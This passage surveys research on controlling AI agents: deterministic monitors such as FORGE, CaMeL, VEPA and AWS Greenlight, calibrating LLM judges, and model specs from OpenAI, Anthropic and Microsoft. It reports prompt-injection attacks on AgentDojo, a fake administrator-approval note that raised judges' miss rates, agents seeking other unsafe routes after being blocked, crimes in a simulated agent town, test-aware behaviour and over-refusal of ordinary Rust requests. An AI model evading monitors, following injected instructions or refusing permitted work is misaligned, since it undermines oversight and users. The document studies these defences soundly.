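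We trust the bridge because we know how steel behaves, and nothing in it could make it behave differently on a particular date. We know less about how people will behave. Most treasurers are honest, but some steal once they control the account, so many clubs require a second signature. In both cases, trust depends on what we know apart from the tests, which is the ratio $P(B)/P(A)$ in the formula.

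For a trained network, those odds depend on how training selects among the rules that fit the data. The selection isn't random, so the number of bad rules doesn't determine the odds. A switch that turns on at an arbitrary date seems unlikely unless someone plants it, since nothing in ordinary training would favour one. A rule such as "behave well when someone is testing you" is more plausible, because training could reward it. Arvan also points out that nobody can safely test how a model would behave with real power over people, and simulations may not be a good guide. His argument identifies a kind of failure that good test results can't rule out, but it doesn't prove that alignment is impossible.

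Arvan concludes that people can make AI systems behave well enough only through the policing, deterrence and social pressure they use on each other. But deterrence depends on the same kind of reasoning he rejects, because someone has to predict from past behaviour that the system will respond to the threat of punishment. The cap on the payments assistant works without this prediction, because the monitor blocks the same transfers whichever rule the assistant has learned.

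## Experiments with fixed rules around AI agents

Several research groups, and recently Amazon, have built agents designed like the payments assistant with its cap. They leave the language model unpredictable and put a deterministic program between it and its tools.

The plan has a precedent in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Such a system may try dangerous actions, so in the 2010s researchers added a "shield", a program that checks each action and blocks the unsafe ones. Ray places monitors for AI agents in this tradition but points out that shielding is an easier problem, because it assumes a finite description of the world and a reliable way to tell which situations are unsafe. An AI agent's actions can contain any text and any amount of money, and some rules about them depend on what the text means.

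### One payment request

Take the transfer that breaks the cap, in which the assistant tries to send the landlord 250 dollars on a day when he has already received 300. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor called FORGE, which would handle the request like this:

1. The assistant proposes an action as a structured request that names a tool (transfer), a recipient (the landlord) and an amount (250 dollars).
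2. The monitor holds the request before it reaches the bank.
3. The monitor gathers the facts its rules need, which are the details of the request, the identity of the user and the relevant earlier events, including the 300 dollars.
4. The monitor looks up the rules and finds the 500-dollar cap, which this transfer would exceed.
5. The monitor refuses the transfer and tells the assistant why.

A rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it. If no rule applies, the monitor follows a default chosen by the operator, which either allows or blocks every action the rules didn't anticipate. The monitor also needs a default for errors, since it can't check the cap if the log is unavailable. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a monitor that blocks the action whenever the rule engine or the software around it fails.

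### What a fixed monitor can enforce

Ray proves that the policies a monitor like this can enforce perfectly are the safety properties for which a program can tell, from the log so far, whether the next action would be a violation. Amer and colleagues' theorem on perfect monitors gives much the same result. If a rule depends on a question such as "does this email contain personal data?", Ray's theorem assumes that the monitor always answers it correctly.

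The proof shows why Ray's monitors can't enforce a rule that isn't a safety property. Some endless sequence of actions breaks such a rule even though the agent could still have complied after every step. The monitor has to allow each step because the agent may yet comply, so it allows the whole violation. The rule about payment confirmations fails in this way. A monitor could enforce it by holding each payment back until the confirmation arrived, but Ray's monitors have to decide at once.

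People who write a policy would also like to check, before relying on it, whether it can ever block anything, since a policy that can't is probably a mistake. An algorithm can always determine this for policies like the cap, where totals only rise and the rules compare them with fixed numbers. The question becomes undecidable if the rules can use two counters that fall as well as rise and can test them for zero, because two such counters can imitate any computer program. A monitor can still enforce such a policy one action at a time, but its author has no general method for checking beforehand whether it can block anything.

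### When the rule depends on a judge

For a rule about meaning, the monitor has to rely on a judge's score. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to show that for any tolerated miss rate, no method using the same information can reduce false blocks below a certain rate. A developer can only choose a trade-off between misses and false blocks along this limit or give the judge more information.

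The judge's misses also add up over a long task. Suppose each action independently has a 10 per cent chance of being a violation, and the judge independently misses each violation 5 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one violation gets through in a 20-step task is then $1-(1-0.1\times 0.05)^{20}$, or about 9.5 per cent.

An engineer can get a guarantee from a fallible judge by calibrating it. She collects $n$ examples of violations, has the judge score them, and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where

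$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\delta \rfloor$$

and $\delta$ is the miss rate she will accept. (The brackets mean rounding down.) If the monitor blocks everything that scores at or above the threshold, it will miss the next violation with probability at most $\delta$. This holds however the judge works, as long as future violations resemble the examples.

With few examples, the only rule this method can certify may be to block everything. Suppose the engineer has 17 violations and sets the threshold at their lowest score. A new violation is as likely as any of the others to have the lowest score of all 18, so it falls below the threshold with probability 1 in 18, or 5.6 per cent. This meets a 10 per cent target, but for a 5 per cent target $k$ is zero and no threshold qualifies. She would need at least 19 examples, or 399 if she divided the 5 per cent equally among the 20 steps of a task.

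Ray ran into this problem in an experiment with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work while attackers hide instructions in documents and messages to redirect them. Twenty-three language models judged 97 legitimate requests and 35 attackers' goals. Ray set the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. At the 5 per cent target, all 23 judges had to block everything. At 10 per cent, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed only 1 per cent of the attacks but blocked 78 per cent of the legitimate requests.

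More examples would solve the 5 per cent problem, but they wouldn't make the judges better at telling attacks from ordinary work, whereas more context might. Ray showed three small models pairs of identical tool calls, with the instruction coming from the user in one and from the output of a tool in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 of 123 pairs, while one with half a billion gave both calls the same score every time.

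The guarantee also depends on nobody tampering with what the judge reads. When Ray added a short note to each attack claiming that an administrator had approved it, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges at a fixed threshold. An engineer can allow for such tampering by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if she knows the largest increase in the miss rate it could cause.

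### Rules about where data came from

Some systems avoid the judge by using rules that depend on a text's source, which software can record, rather than its meaning. CaMeL, published by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, makes a plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. If the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber's invoice, the plan is to read the invoice, find the amount and pay the plumber. A sentence hidden in the invoice can't add a step that emails the user's contacts, but the invoice can still state an inflated amount.

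*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for a system with no defence. The reduction of seven percentage points seems modest, given that CaMeL rules out a whole class of attack.

FORGE lets the agent plan as it goes and records which events may have influenced which others. Its monitor can then apply rules such as

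$$\text{ExternalSend}(a) \wedge \text{Tainted}(a) \wedge \text{HasSecret}(a) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Deny}(a).$$

This blocks an action $a$ if it sends something outside the organisation, untrusted material may have influenced it, and it may carry secret data. The "untrusted" and "secret" labels both spread automatically. If the agent reads a vendor's document, everything it does afterwards with that document in view is labelled untrusted. The monitor doesn't need to recognise an attack, but it will also block a harmless external email written after the agent has read both a vendor's document and a secret file, even if the email mentions neither.

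Palumbo and colleagues first tried this rule on a small scale. They gave agents a document with hidden instructions to send secret merger plans to an outsider. An agent whose prompt forbade leaks sent the plans in all five trials, and an agent behind the monitor sent them in none. Five trials without a leak are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent, so confidence in the monitor comes more from its design than from these trials.

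The comparison on AgentDojo was larger, with five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones. All four versions in the table included a simple defence, which was to repeat the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

| Further defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A language model picks the tools the agent may use | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
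| FORGE: no important action once untrusted text is in view | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE: each action checked for whether the user asked for it and where its details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The more detailed rules nearly doubled the number of completed tasks and let through about as few attacks as the less detailed ones. Both versions of FORGE still completed fewer tasks than the looser defence of selecting tools, so an operator has to decide how many completed tasks to give up to prevent the last few attacks.

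FORGE's guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the record it consults is accurate. FORGE intercepts tool calls in the agent frameworks it supports and web requests made through two common software libraries. It does not intercept network connections that code opens in other ways.

### What the agent does after a refusal

When a monitor refuses an action, the agent reads the refusal and decides what to do next. Ray shows that this makes monitors hard to evaluate on recordings. Two agents might behave identically without a monitor, but when a monitor blocks their first action, one gives up and the other attempts another violation. Recordings made without the monitor can't reveal this difference, so the developer has to run the agents with the monitor switched on.

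Ray did this with a small agent on the 949 attacked tasks, using two different judges as monitors:

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | None | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |

The stricter monitor was effective mainly because it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. The monitors also seem to have caused some attacks to succeed. Across 389 matched tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lighter monitor, but 22 succeeded only with it. The figures for the stricter monitor were 34 and 5. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a monitor as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next, although some of them may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

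The most discouraging result of this kind comes from a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that the monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This effect is known as the "verifier tax". The survey calls it the most consequential finding in the field, but warns that it rests on a single study that nobody has replicated.

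FORGE had the opposite result on a related benchmark, in which agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop under long written policies. Palumbo and colleagues turned the policies into rules enforced by a monitor and tested three leading models on 164 tasks, four times each. With the monitor, average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent for the airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent for the shop. On the airline tasks where the monitor blocked something, success rose by 31 percentage points. However, one model's success on the airline tasks fell from 82.5 to 81.0 per cent.

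One likely reason for the difference is that FORGE gives the agent a reason when it blocks an action. An agent that tries to cancel a booking before checking whether the customer is eligible can then go back and check. FORGE's rules also came from the policies the agents had to follow in the tasks, so a blocked action was often a mistake in the task as well. With other models or less suitable rules, an agent might only look for a way around the refusal. The two studies differ in too many respects to give a general figure for how monitoring affects task performance.

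### Turning written policies into code

Companies usually write their policies in ordinary prose, so somebody has to turn them into rules that a monitor can apply. Mondl and colleagues had a language model draft such rules for an agent that works with medical records, using Cedar, a language for access policies. A program checked the draft for errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether the rules matched the meaning of the prose.

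The prose policy had 88 rules, of which earlier researchers had coded 23 by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of 300 ordinary tasks performed with those 23 rules in force. None of the recordings contained a violation of the hand-coded rules, but the generated rules would have blocked 167 of the 300. Mondl and colleagues conclude that the generated rules cover much more of the policy than the hand-coded ones.

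The generated rules do seem to cover more, but they would also have blocked the agent in 85 of the 86 recordings where it tried to change a medical record. An agent under these rules might be able to do little more than read. The replays can't settle this, because a recorded agent can't respond to a refusal. The two rules that denied actions most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before a change, and a live agent might simply have done both and tried again. The study measures coverage, not task completion. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers who find a policy too restrictive may switch it off entirely.

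The generated rules may also have the wrong meaning, which is a common fault in such translations. On one benchmark cited in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from prose into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. Palumbo and colleagues, who also use a language model to translate policies, say that its output has no formal guarantee and needs checking before deployment.

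### AWS Greenlight

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced a commercial service of this kind in December 2026, called Greenlight, which is still in preview. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued for the service by saying that an agent that makes an error in 0.1 per cent of its steps has only about a 35 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. If the errors are independent, the chance is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. The argument also assumes that a single error spoils the task, which is reasonable for moving money but less so for work that somebody will check.

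Customers describe their rules in plain language, and a language model drafts formal versions. Before the rules take effect, Greenlight searches them for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action, according to Millward's *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026). For example, permission to read customer files and permission to send email may each be harmless, but together they allow a leak. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) reports that the service considers every order in which the agent could call its tools and looks for one that breaks a rule. While the agent runs, a gateway outside it checks each tool call and denies access to any tool or network address that the customer hasn't approved.

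Searching in advance is the main improvement over a monitor that only enforces its rules. A successful proof covers every sequence that the service's model can represent, including those nobody has tried. AWS says of automated reasoning in general that a valid result means the output satisfies every constraint "you defined", so the proof does not cover a constraint that the customer forgot.

The analyst Frank Dickson, whom CBINEWS quotes, lists further assumptions from AWS's documentation:

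- The tools do what they report. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't detect the mistake.
- The rules or the tool calls contain the facts that matter. Greenlight doesn't know who is an administrator unless one of them supplies this.
- Values have the expected spelling. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another.
- The agent uses the gateway that the customer named. The check on permissions doesn't establish that the agent can't reach a different one.

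Some of the checks also end without an answer. Dickson expects writing the right rules to be the harder problem, because many companies' real policies are known only to a few experienced employees or consist of exceptions that nobody wrote down.

### Rules that change after deployment

Greenlight also proposes improved rules when an agent meets new situations, which the customer's staff approve or reject. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tests a more automatic version, in which enforcement is deterministic but the rules change with experience.

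VEPA describes each event in eight fields, such as the action, the kind of data and the recipient. One rule might refuse any event in which the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation. After each batch of events, the system is told which of its decisions were wrong, and a language model proposes changes to the rules. A program then rejects any rule set in which two rules could give opposite verdicts on the same event.

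A new rule has no effect until enough evidence supports it. VEPA counts how often the rule would have been right ($s$) and wrong ($c$), and models its error rate with the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(\alpha_0 + c,\; \beta_0 + s),$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ describe what the designers believed beforehand. The rule becomes active when a cautious upper estimate of the error rate is low enough. For instance, if every error rate was equally likely at the start and the rule has been right 20 times out of 20, the 95 per cent upper estimate is $1-0.05^{1/21}$, or about 13 per cent. If later evidence goes against an active rule, the rule loses its authority.

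Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on recorded agent behaviour labelled safe or unsafe. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a system misses unsafe events or refuses safe ones. By the last round, VEPA's rules covered 80 to 89 per cent of new events. On those events, the rules scored 0.81 on one benchmark and 0.76 on another, 0.02 and 0.09 higher than the best alternative. On a mixture of all three benchmarks, VEPA scored 0.86, compared with 0.80 for a system that keeps its lessons as prose and has a language model apply them. Removing the program that checks new rules lowered VEPA's score by 0.13, more than any other change.

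These scores show that deterministic rules can still give many wrong verdicts. A language model fills in some of the eight fields, and if it records a confidential file as public, the rule will give the same wrong verdict every time. Nguyen and colleagues state that their guarantee starts only after the model has filled in the fields. VEPA adds evidence that engineers can combine deterministic enforcement with frequent correction, and that checking each correction is worthwhile.

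### Prevention and deterrence in a simulated town

A monitor prevents violations, but people mostly control each other's behaviour by punishing violations afterwards. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated town of ten AI agents, all running on a version of the model Grok. The agents could talk, work, vote and make laws. They could also commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers ran each version of the town five times, for three simulated days each time.

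| Response to crime | Crimes in five runs | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 |
| Punishment if a report happened to be proven | 267 | 18 |
| Punishment, with a signed record as proof | 260 | 9 |
| A monitor refused every crime | 0 | 0 |

An agent called Anchor committed most of the crimes. It had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated being reported as more conflict. The other agents committed fewer crimes when punishment was possible, but Anchor committed more.

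Few victims reported crimes in this experiment, because they had to go to the police station to do so. In a later experiment, victims could report from anywhere, and the signed record proved 92 per cent of reports, compared with 42 per cent when agents had to rely on witnesses. Even so, a punished agent typically committed its next crime within one simulated hour. This is weak evidence against Arvan's view that people can control AI systems by policing and deterring them as they do each other, because the experiment used one model and a single offender whose instructions encouraged conflict.

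Prevention reduced crime to zero by construction. Each crime was a separately named tool, so the monitor could block it by name alone, just as engineers could disable a harmful command that always carried a label. In one run of a version that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents that used up their quota of intimidation moved on to punching. Preventing crime was also not enough to keep the town going. In one of three early runs with no crime, most of the agents ran out of energy and died.

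The last experiment divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the monitor for everyone. There were no crimes when that organisation was honest, but when it cheated, the monitor let through 71 crimes by the organisation's own agents and upheld all 55 of its false accusations. A shared record that each organisation checked for itself prevented both problems in all ten runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record system they tested, which is a reason for caution, but they published their plans in advance and reported every run. By this result, a monitor's guarantee also depends on everyone who relies on the monitor being able to trust its operator.

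### Harm done through permitted actions

When the conditions hold, a fixed monitor gives a strong guarantee about any action whose relevant details are in the request or the log. It works with any model and against any attacker, and it adds little delay. FORGE typically returned a verdict in less than a millisecond.

The guarantee doesn't cover harm that an agent does through actions the rules permit. On AgentDojo, FORGE blocked every forbidden tool call, but a few attacks still succeeded through the agent's final written reply, which the monitor didn't check. The monitor could have intercepted the reply, but it would have needed a judge to decide whether the text was harmful. Similarly, the rules in the simulated town covered which tool an agent used but not whether its messages misled anyone.

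Baracaldo describes cases in which conversations with a chatbot drew users into delusional thinking and put lives at risk. The chatbot made no tool calls, so a monitor on its tools would have had nothing to block. Part of the problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers can't yet define sycophancy precisely, and Baracaldo knows of no deterministic way to prevent it. She considers probabilistic methods the best available. Where part of a rule is concrete, she recommends using both kinds of control. For example, a program can block a list of forbidden words while a trained model looks for hateful speech that avoids them.

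The evidence about how well these systems work in practice is also much weaker than the guarantees. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates only 6 of its 38 studies as having a low risk of bias. It gives seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, which means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. More trials would improve the estimates of how many tasks an agent can complete behind a monitor. But the guarantee still wouldn't cover a harmful email that the rules permit, because the monitor would still check the recipient's address and not what the message persuades the recipient to do.

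## Experiments with written rules for language models

A program outside the model can't check what a message will persuade its reader to do, so developers try to make the model itself behave well. The largest developers publish documents in ordinary language that describe how their models should answer, when they should refuse and whose instructions come first. They write these rules before deployment but enforce them mainly by training, so enforcement is probabilistic even for a rule that contains the word "never".

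### From a document to behaviour

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to train models on written rules. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers train it on the revisions. An AI grader then compares further answers using the same principles, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. Rule-based rewards split the rules into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains profanity", and combine the results into a score. In deliberative alignment, developers teach the model to reason through the written rules before it replies.

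Suppose a developer wants its model to suggest a professional adviser whenever it discusses someone's investments. The developer collects requests about pensions and shares and has the model answer each one several times. A grader ranks the answers using the rule, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the top-ranked ones more probable. When a user later asks about a mortgage, no program looks up the rule or blocks an answer that breaks it. A model trained by deliberative alignment may recall the rule in its reasoning, but nothing forces its answer to follow the rule.

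Errors can occur at each step. The grader may misread the rule, the practice requests may leave out mortgages, and the model may learn a similar but unintended habit, such as recommending an adviser to someone who asked what a share is.

### Three developers' documents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) starts from three goals: to release models that help users and developers, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company's "license to operate". These goals can conflict, so OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command. Its own rules outrank instructions from businesses that build products on the model, and those outrank instructions from users. The document also contains many explicit rules, such as "don't have an agenda", with worked examples.

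OpenAI chose the ranking because it doesn't want a model to decide for itself what is good for the world. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic mostly chooses to cultivate good values that its Claude models apply in context, rather than give them clear rules to follow. One reason is that rules may not cover every situation, and Anthropic thinks Claude is capable enough to be trusted to use its judgement, as experienced professionals are, without a rigid checklist. Anthropic also believes that training a model on a narrow rule can have broad effects on its character. For example, if Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, it might learn more generally to protect itself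 at the user's expense.

Anthropic still keeps a short list of hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. It considers fixed rules worthwhile where mistakes would be very serious, or where a model's openness to argument would encourage people to manipulate it. These constraints only forbid actions, so Claude can satisfy all of them at once by refusing. The rest of the document relies more on judgement, but Shany points out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that it also defines terms, ranks priorities, gives examples and separates strong duties from weak ones.

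Microsoft published a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026) in September. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), the draft also ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft drafted these rules because, as it says in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI), it wants systems that work on particular problems within limits, not an unbounded entity with a high degree of autonomy.

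Suppose the payments assistant's 500-dollar cap exists only as a line in the bank's instructions, and the user needs 2,000 dollars for the hospital. Under OpenAI's ranking, the bank's instruction outranks the user's, so the assistant should refuse. Anthropic also expects Claude to give weight to a business's instructions, but would want it to consider the cap's purpose and look for another way to help. Under Microsoft's draft, the assistant should leave the deposit unpaid rather than route it through a friend's account. In all three cases, whether the assistant behaves as intended depends on how well the training worked.

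OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Nobody can measure compliance with Microsoft's draft yet, because Microsoft hasn't used it in training. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

### 300,000 requests that force a choice

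Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for gaps and conflicts in these documents by generating requests that set two values against each other, so that no model could fully satisfy both. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in real conversations with Claude, and one of three language models wrote a request for each pair. In one request, someone who is presenting to a board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. The models also wrote versions of each request in which the user already leans towards one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests, of which the researchers identified 300,000 as reasonably distinct.

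Twelve models then answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each value, a grader placed every answer on a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). If $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$, the disagreement over request $x$ is

$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1,v_2\}} \text{SD}(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v),$$

where SD is the standard deviation. The researchers counted disagreement as high from 1.5 upward. If six models strongly favour a value and score 6, while the other six are neutral and score 3, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5.

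At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Every request was designed to be difficult, so these figures don't measure how often models diverge in ordinary use. They also don't show that any company's rules are at fault, since Claude and Grok may differ because their developers want different things.

To trace disagreement to a document, the researchers compared the answers of five OpenAI models with the April 2025 version of the Model Spec, then the only detailed public document of its kind. Three models from different companies (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) graded each answer, using the whole document and the request. An answer passed if at least two graders rated it compliant.

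| Verdicts on the five OpenAI models | 1,000 random requests | 1,000 requests on which these models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The bottom row matters most for the argument because if five models try different approaches and all of them fail, there may be no answer that would pass. The share of requests that all five models failed rose from 0.7 per cent where the models disagreed least to 9.7 per cent where they disagreed most. The researchers read examples and found rules that contradicted each other and rules that reasonable readers could interpret differently.

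Disagreement is therefore useful for finding passages that may be faulty, but it doesn't prove that they are. Requests on which all five models failed were 4.6 times as common in the right-hand column, but requests on which at least one failed were also 3.4 times as common. Part of the increase may be because these requests are hard. Five models from one developer may also share a flaw that makes them all fail even though the document permits a good answer.

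The middle row suggests that contradictions explain only a small part of the failures. On 77 per cent of the disputed requests, the graders passed at least one model's answer, so in their judgement the document allowed an acceptable answer.

### Graders who disagree

These results depend on the graders, which often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as problematic, o3 35.5 per cent and Gemini 36.5 per cent. Any two graders agreed between 68 and 77 per cent of the time, about 72 per cent on average.

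Some of that agreement is luck. Two graders who each flagged 40 per cent of answers at random would agree about 52 per cent of the time, because they would both flag 16 per cent and both pass 36 per cent. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. If $A$ is the actual agreement and $C$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{A-C}{1-C} = \frac{0.72-0.52}{1-0.52} \approx 0.42.$$

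A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no better than chance.

These requests have no answer key, so we can't calculate the graders' error rates directly, but we can find a minimum. If every answer has one correct verdict, at least one grader is wrong whenever two disagree. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 disagreed on about 32 per cent of the answers, so at least one of them must have been wrong on about 16 per cent or more of all the answers.

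Taking a majority of three graders should help, but even a fairly accurate majority could distort the results. If it wrongly failed 5 per cent of acceptable answers, independently for each answer, the chance that at least one of five acceptable answers would fail is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23 per cent. The figure for the random requests was 23.9 per cent, which is compatible with OpenAI's models breaking their rules on very few of those requests, but also with many real violations that the graders caught. The much higher figure for the disputed requests is harder to explain by errors of this size.

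The researchers checked the graders' disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules rather than carelessness. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college, and the model supplied one. o3 rated the response acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated the omissions a violation of the rule on factual accuracy. The Model Spec didn't specify whether an omission can count as an inaccuracy. In another case, the graders disagreed about whether a simplified example of how banks assess loans needed a disclaimer about financial advice.

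The same problem affects training, where AI graders supply much of the feedback. If one grader rewards the curriculum and another penalises it, the model gets inconsistent feedback on omissions.

### How well models follow their own developers' rules

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe *SpecEval* as the first systematic audit of models against their own providers' published rules. It measures compliance more directly than the stress test, which set values against each other. Their software turns the statements in a developer's document into varied test requests and has language models score the answers. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84 per cent on Anthropic's previous constitution.

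Each company is marked on rules it wrote itself, so the score shouldn't be used to rank how well companies control their models. Anthropic's earlier constitution was largely a set of broad principles, while OpenAI's document is much more detailed. If the rules don't mention disclaimers, an answer can hardly break them by mishandling one, so a developer could raise its score by publishing vaguer rules.

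Grading errors can also change the meaning of a score considerably. Suppose graders fail 16 per cent of a model's answers. If they wrongly fail a share $\alpha$ of compliant answers and miss a share $\beta$ of violations, the true violation rate is

$$\frac{0.16-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

This comes to about 12 per cent if both error rates are 5 per cent, and 7.5 per cent if both are 10 per cent. An auditor therefore needs to know the graders' error rates on these rules before treating the figure as the model's violation rate.

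Both audits are more than a year old and tested models that their developers have since replaced. They show that leading models in 2025 did not reliably follow written rules, at least on requests designed to test them. These results don't give the violation rate of a model trained on the 2026 constitution.

### Specific rules or general principles

Anthropic prefers judgement partly because it claims that models generalise better from values than from unexplained rules. An earlier experiment by its researchers gives this claim some support. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained models with feedback from AI graders that had a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models learned to avoid problems the principle doesn't mention, such as expressing a desire for power. More detailed principles still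 gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

According to Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, *C3AI* (Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) found that the specificity, abstraction and positive or negative phrasing of principles made a significant difference, but that the patterns for base models were the opposite of those for fine-tuned ones. A principle that looks effective before fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to what the fine-tuned model will do.

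These results favour using both kinds of rule, which OpenAI and Anthropic already do in different proportions. They don't show which proportion is better, because neither experiment compared anything like the full Model Spec with the full 2026 constitution. A fair test would train one copy of a model on each document and grade both copies on the same requests, using a standard of good behaviour that didn't come from either document.

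Outsiders can often tell whether a model broke a rule that forbids a particular act, but general principles are harder to check, even if models learn them well. If a developer asks for good judgement, a bad answer may be a violation or just a choice that an outsider would have made differently. Anthropic accepts this trade-off for most behaviour and uses hard constraints where it considers predictability more important.

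### Silent rules, conflicting rules and rules not followed

A bad answer can have three different causes. The rules may be silent about the case, two rules may conflict, or the model may fail to follow a clear rule. The answer alone often won't reveal which, but comparing several models and several graders gives some indication:

| Pattern in the verdicts | Likely cause | Would a better document help? |
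|---|---|---|
| The answers differ greatly, and all pass | The rules are silent about the difference | Yes, if someone adds the missing detail |
| Graders disagree about the same answer | The rules are silent about what a word covers | Yes, with definitions and examples |
| The answers differ greatly, and all fail | Two rules conflict | Yes, with an exception or a ranking |
| Some answers pass and others fail | Some models don't follow a rule they could have followed | Very little |

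In one request, a user in danger asked how to make self-defence tools. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. All the answers passed because the Model Spec didn't distinguish between a helpful refusal and a bare one. OpenAI could fix this by adding one sentence to it. It can't write such a sentence for every case in advance, for the reasons Hart gave about vehicles in the park, but it can add one whenever a test reveals a gap.

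Conflicts are harder to fix because someone has to decide which rule should take priority. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but they should also restrict information that could cause harm. When a request could come from a researcher or from someone dangerous, a model breaks one of these rules whether it answers or refuses. The chain of command ranks OpenAI above the user, but it doesn't settle a conflict between two OpenAI rules of equal rank. The researchers attribute the conflict partly to a gap in the restrictions, which didn't mention the particular risks involved.

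Microsoft's instruction to fail a task rather than break a rule resolves one common conflict in advance. It doesn't help when the task is to protect someone and obeying a rule would prevent that. Anthropic's hard constraints don't conflict with each other because they never require an action. This works for a short list of prohibitions but not for a whole policy, because a model that refused everything would comply perfectly.

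Rewording a rule helps least when the rule is already clear but the model doesn't follow it. One user asked for code using "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language in which "unsafe" is an ordinary technical term. Several larger models refused the request, while smaller ones treated it as harmless. The researchers suggest that extra safety training may have made the larger models too quick to refuse. If so, training to strengthen one rule led the models to break another, and adding more safety rules could make the problem worse.

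Telling this failure from a conflict between rules sometimes requires judgement. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues see a conflict between the Model Spec's rules on accuracy and its instruction to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. But the Model Spec also contains a similar example, in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moral objections. If that example covers the essay, the models should have written it under the existing rules. OpenAI could settle the matter by adding an example about vaccines, but would still have to train the models to follow it.

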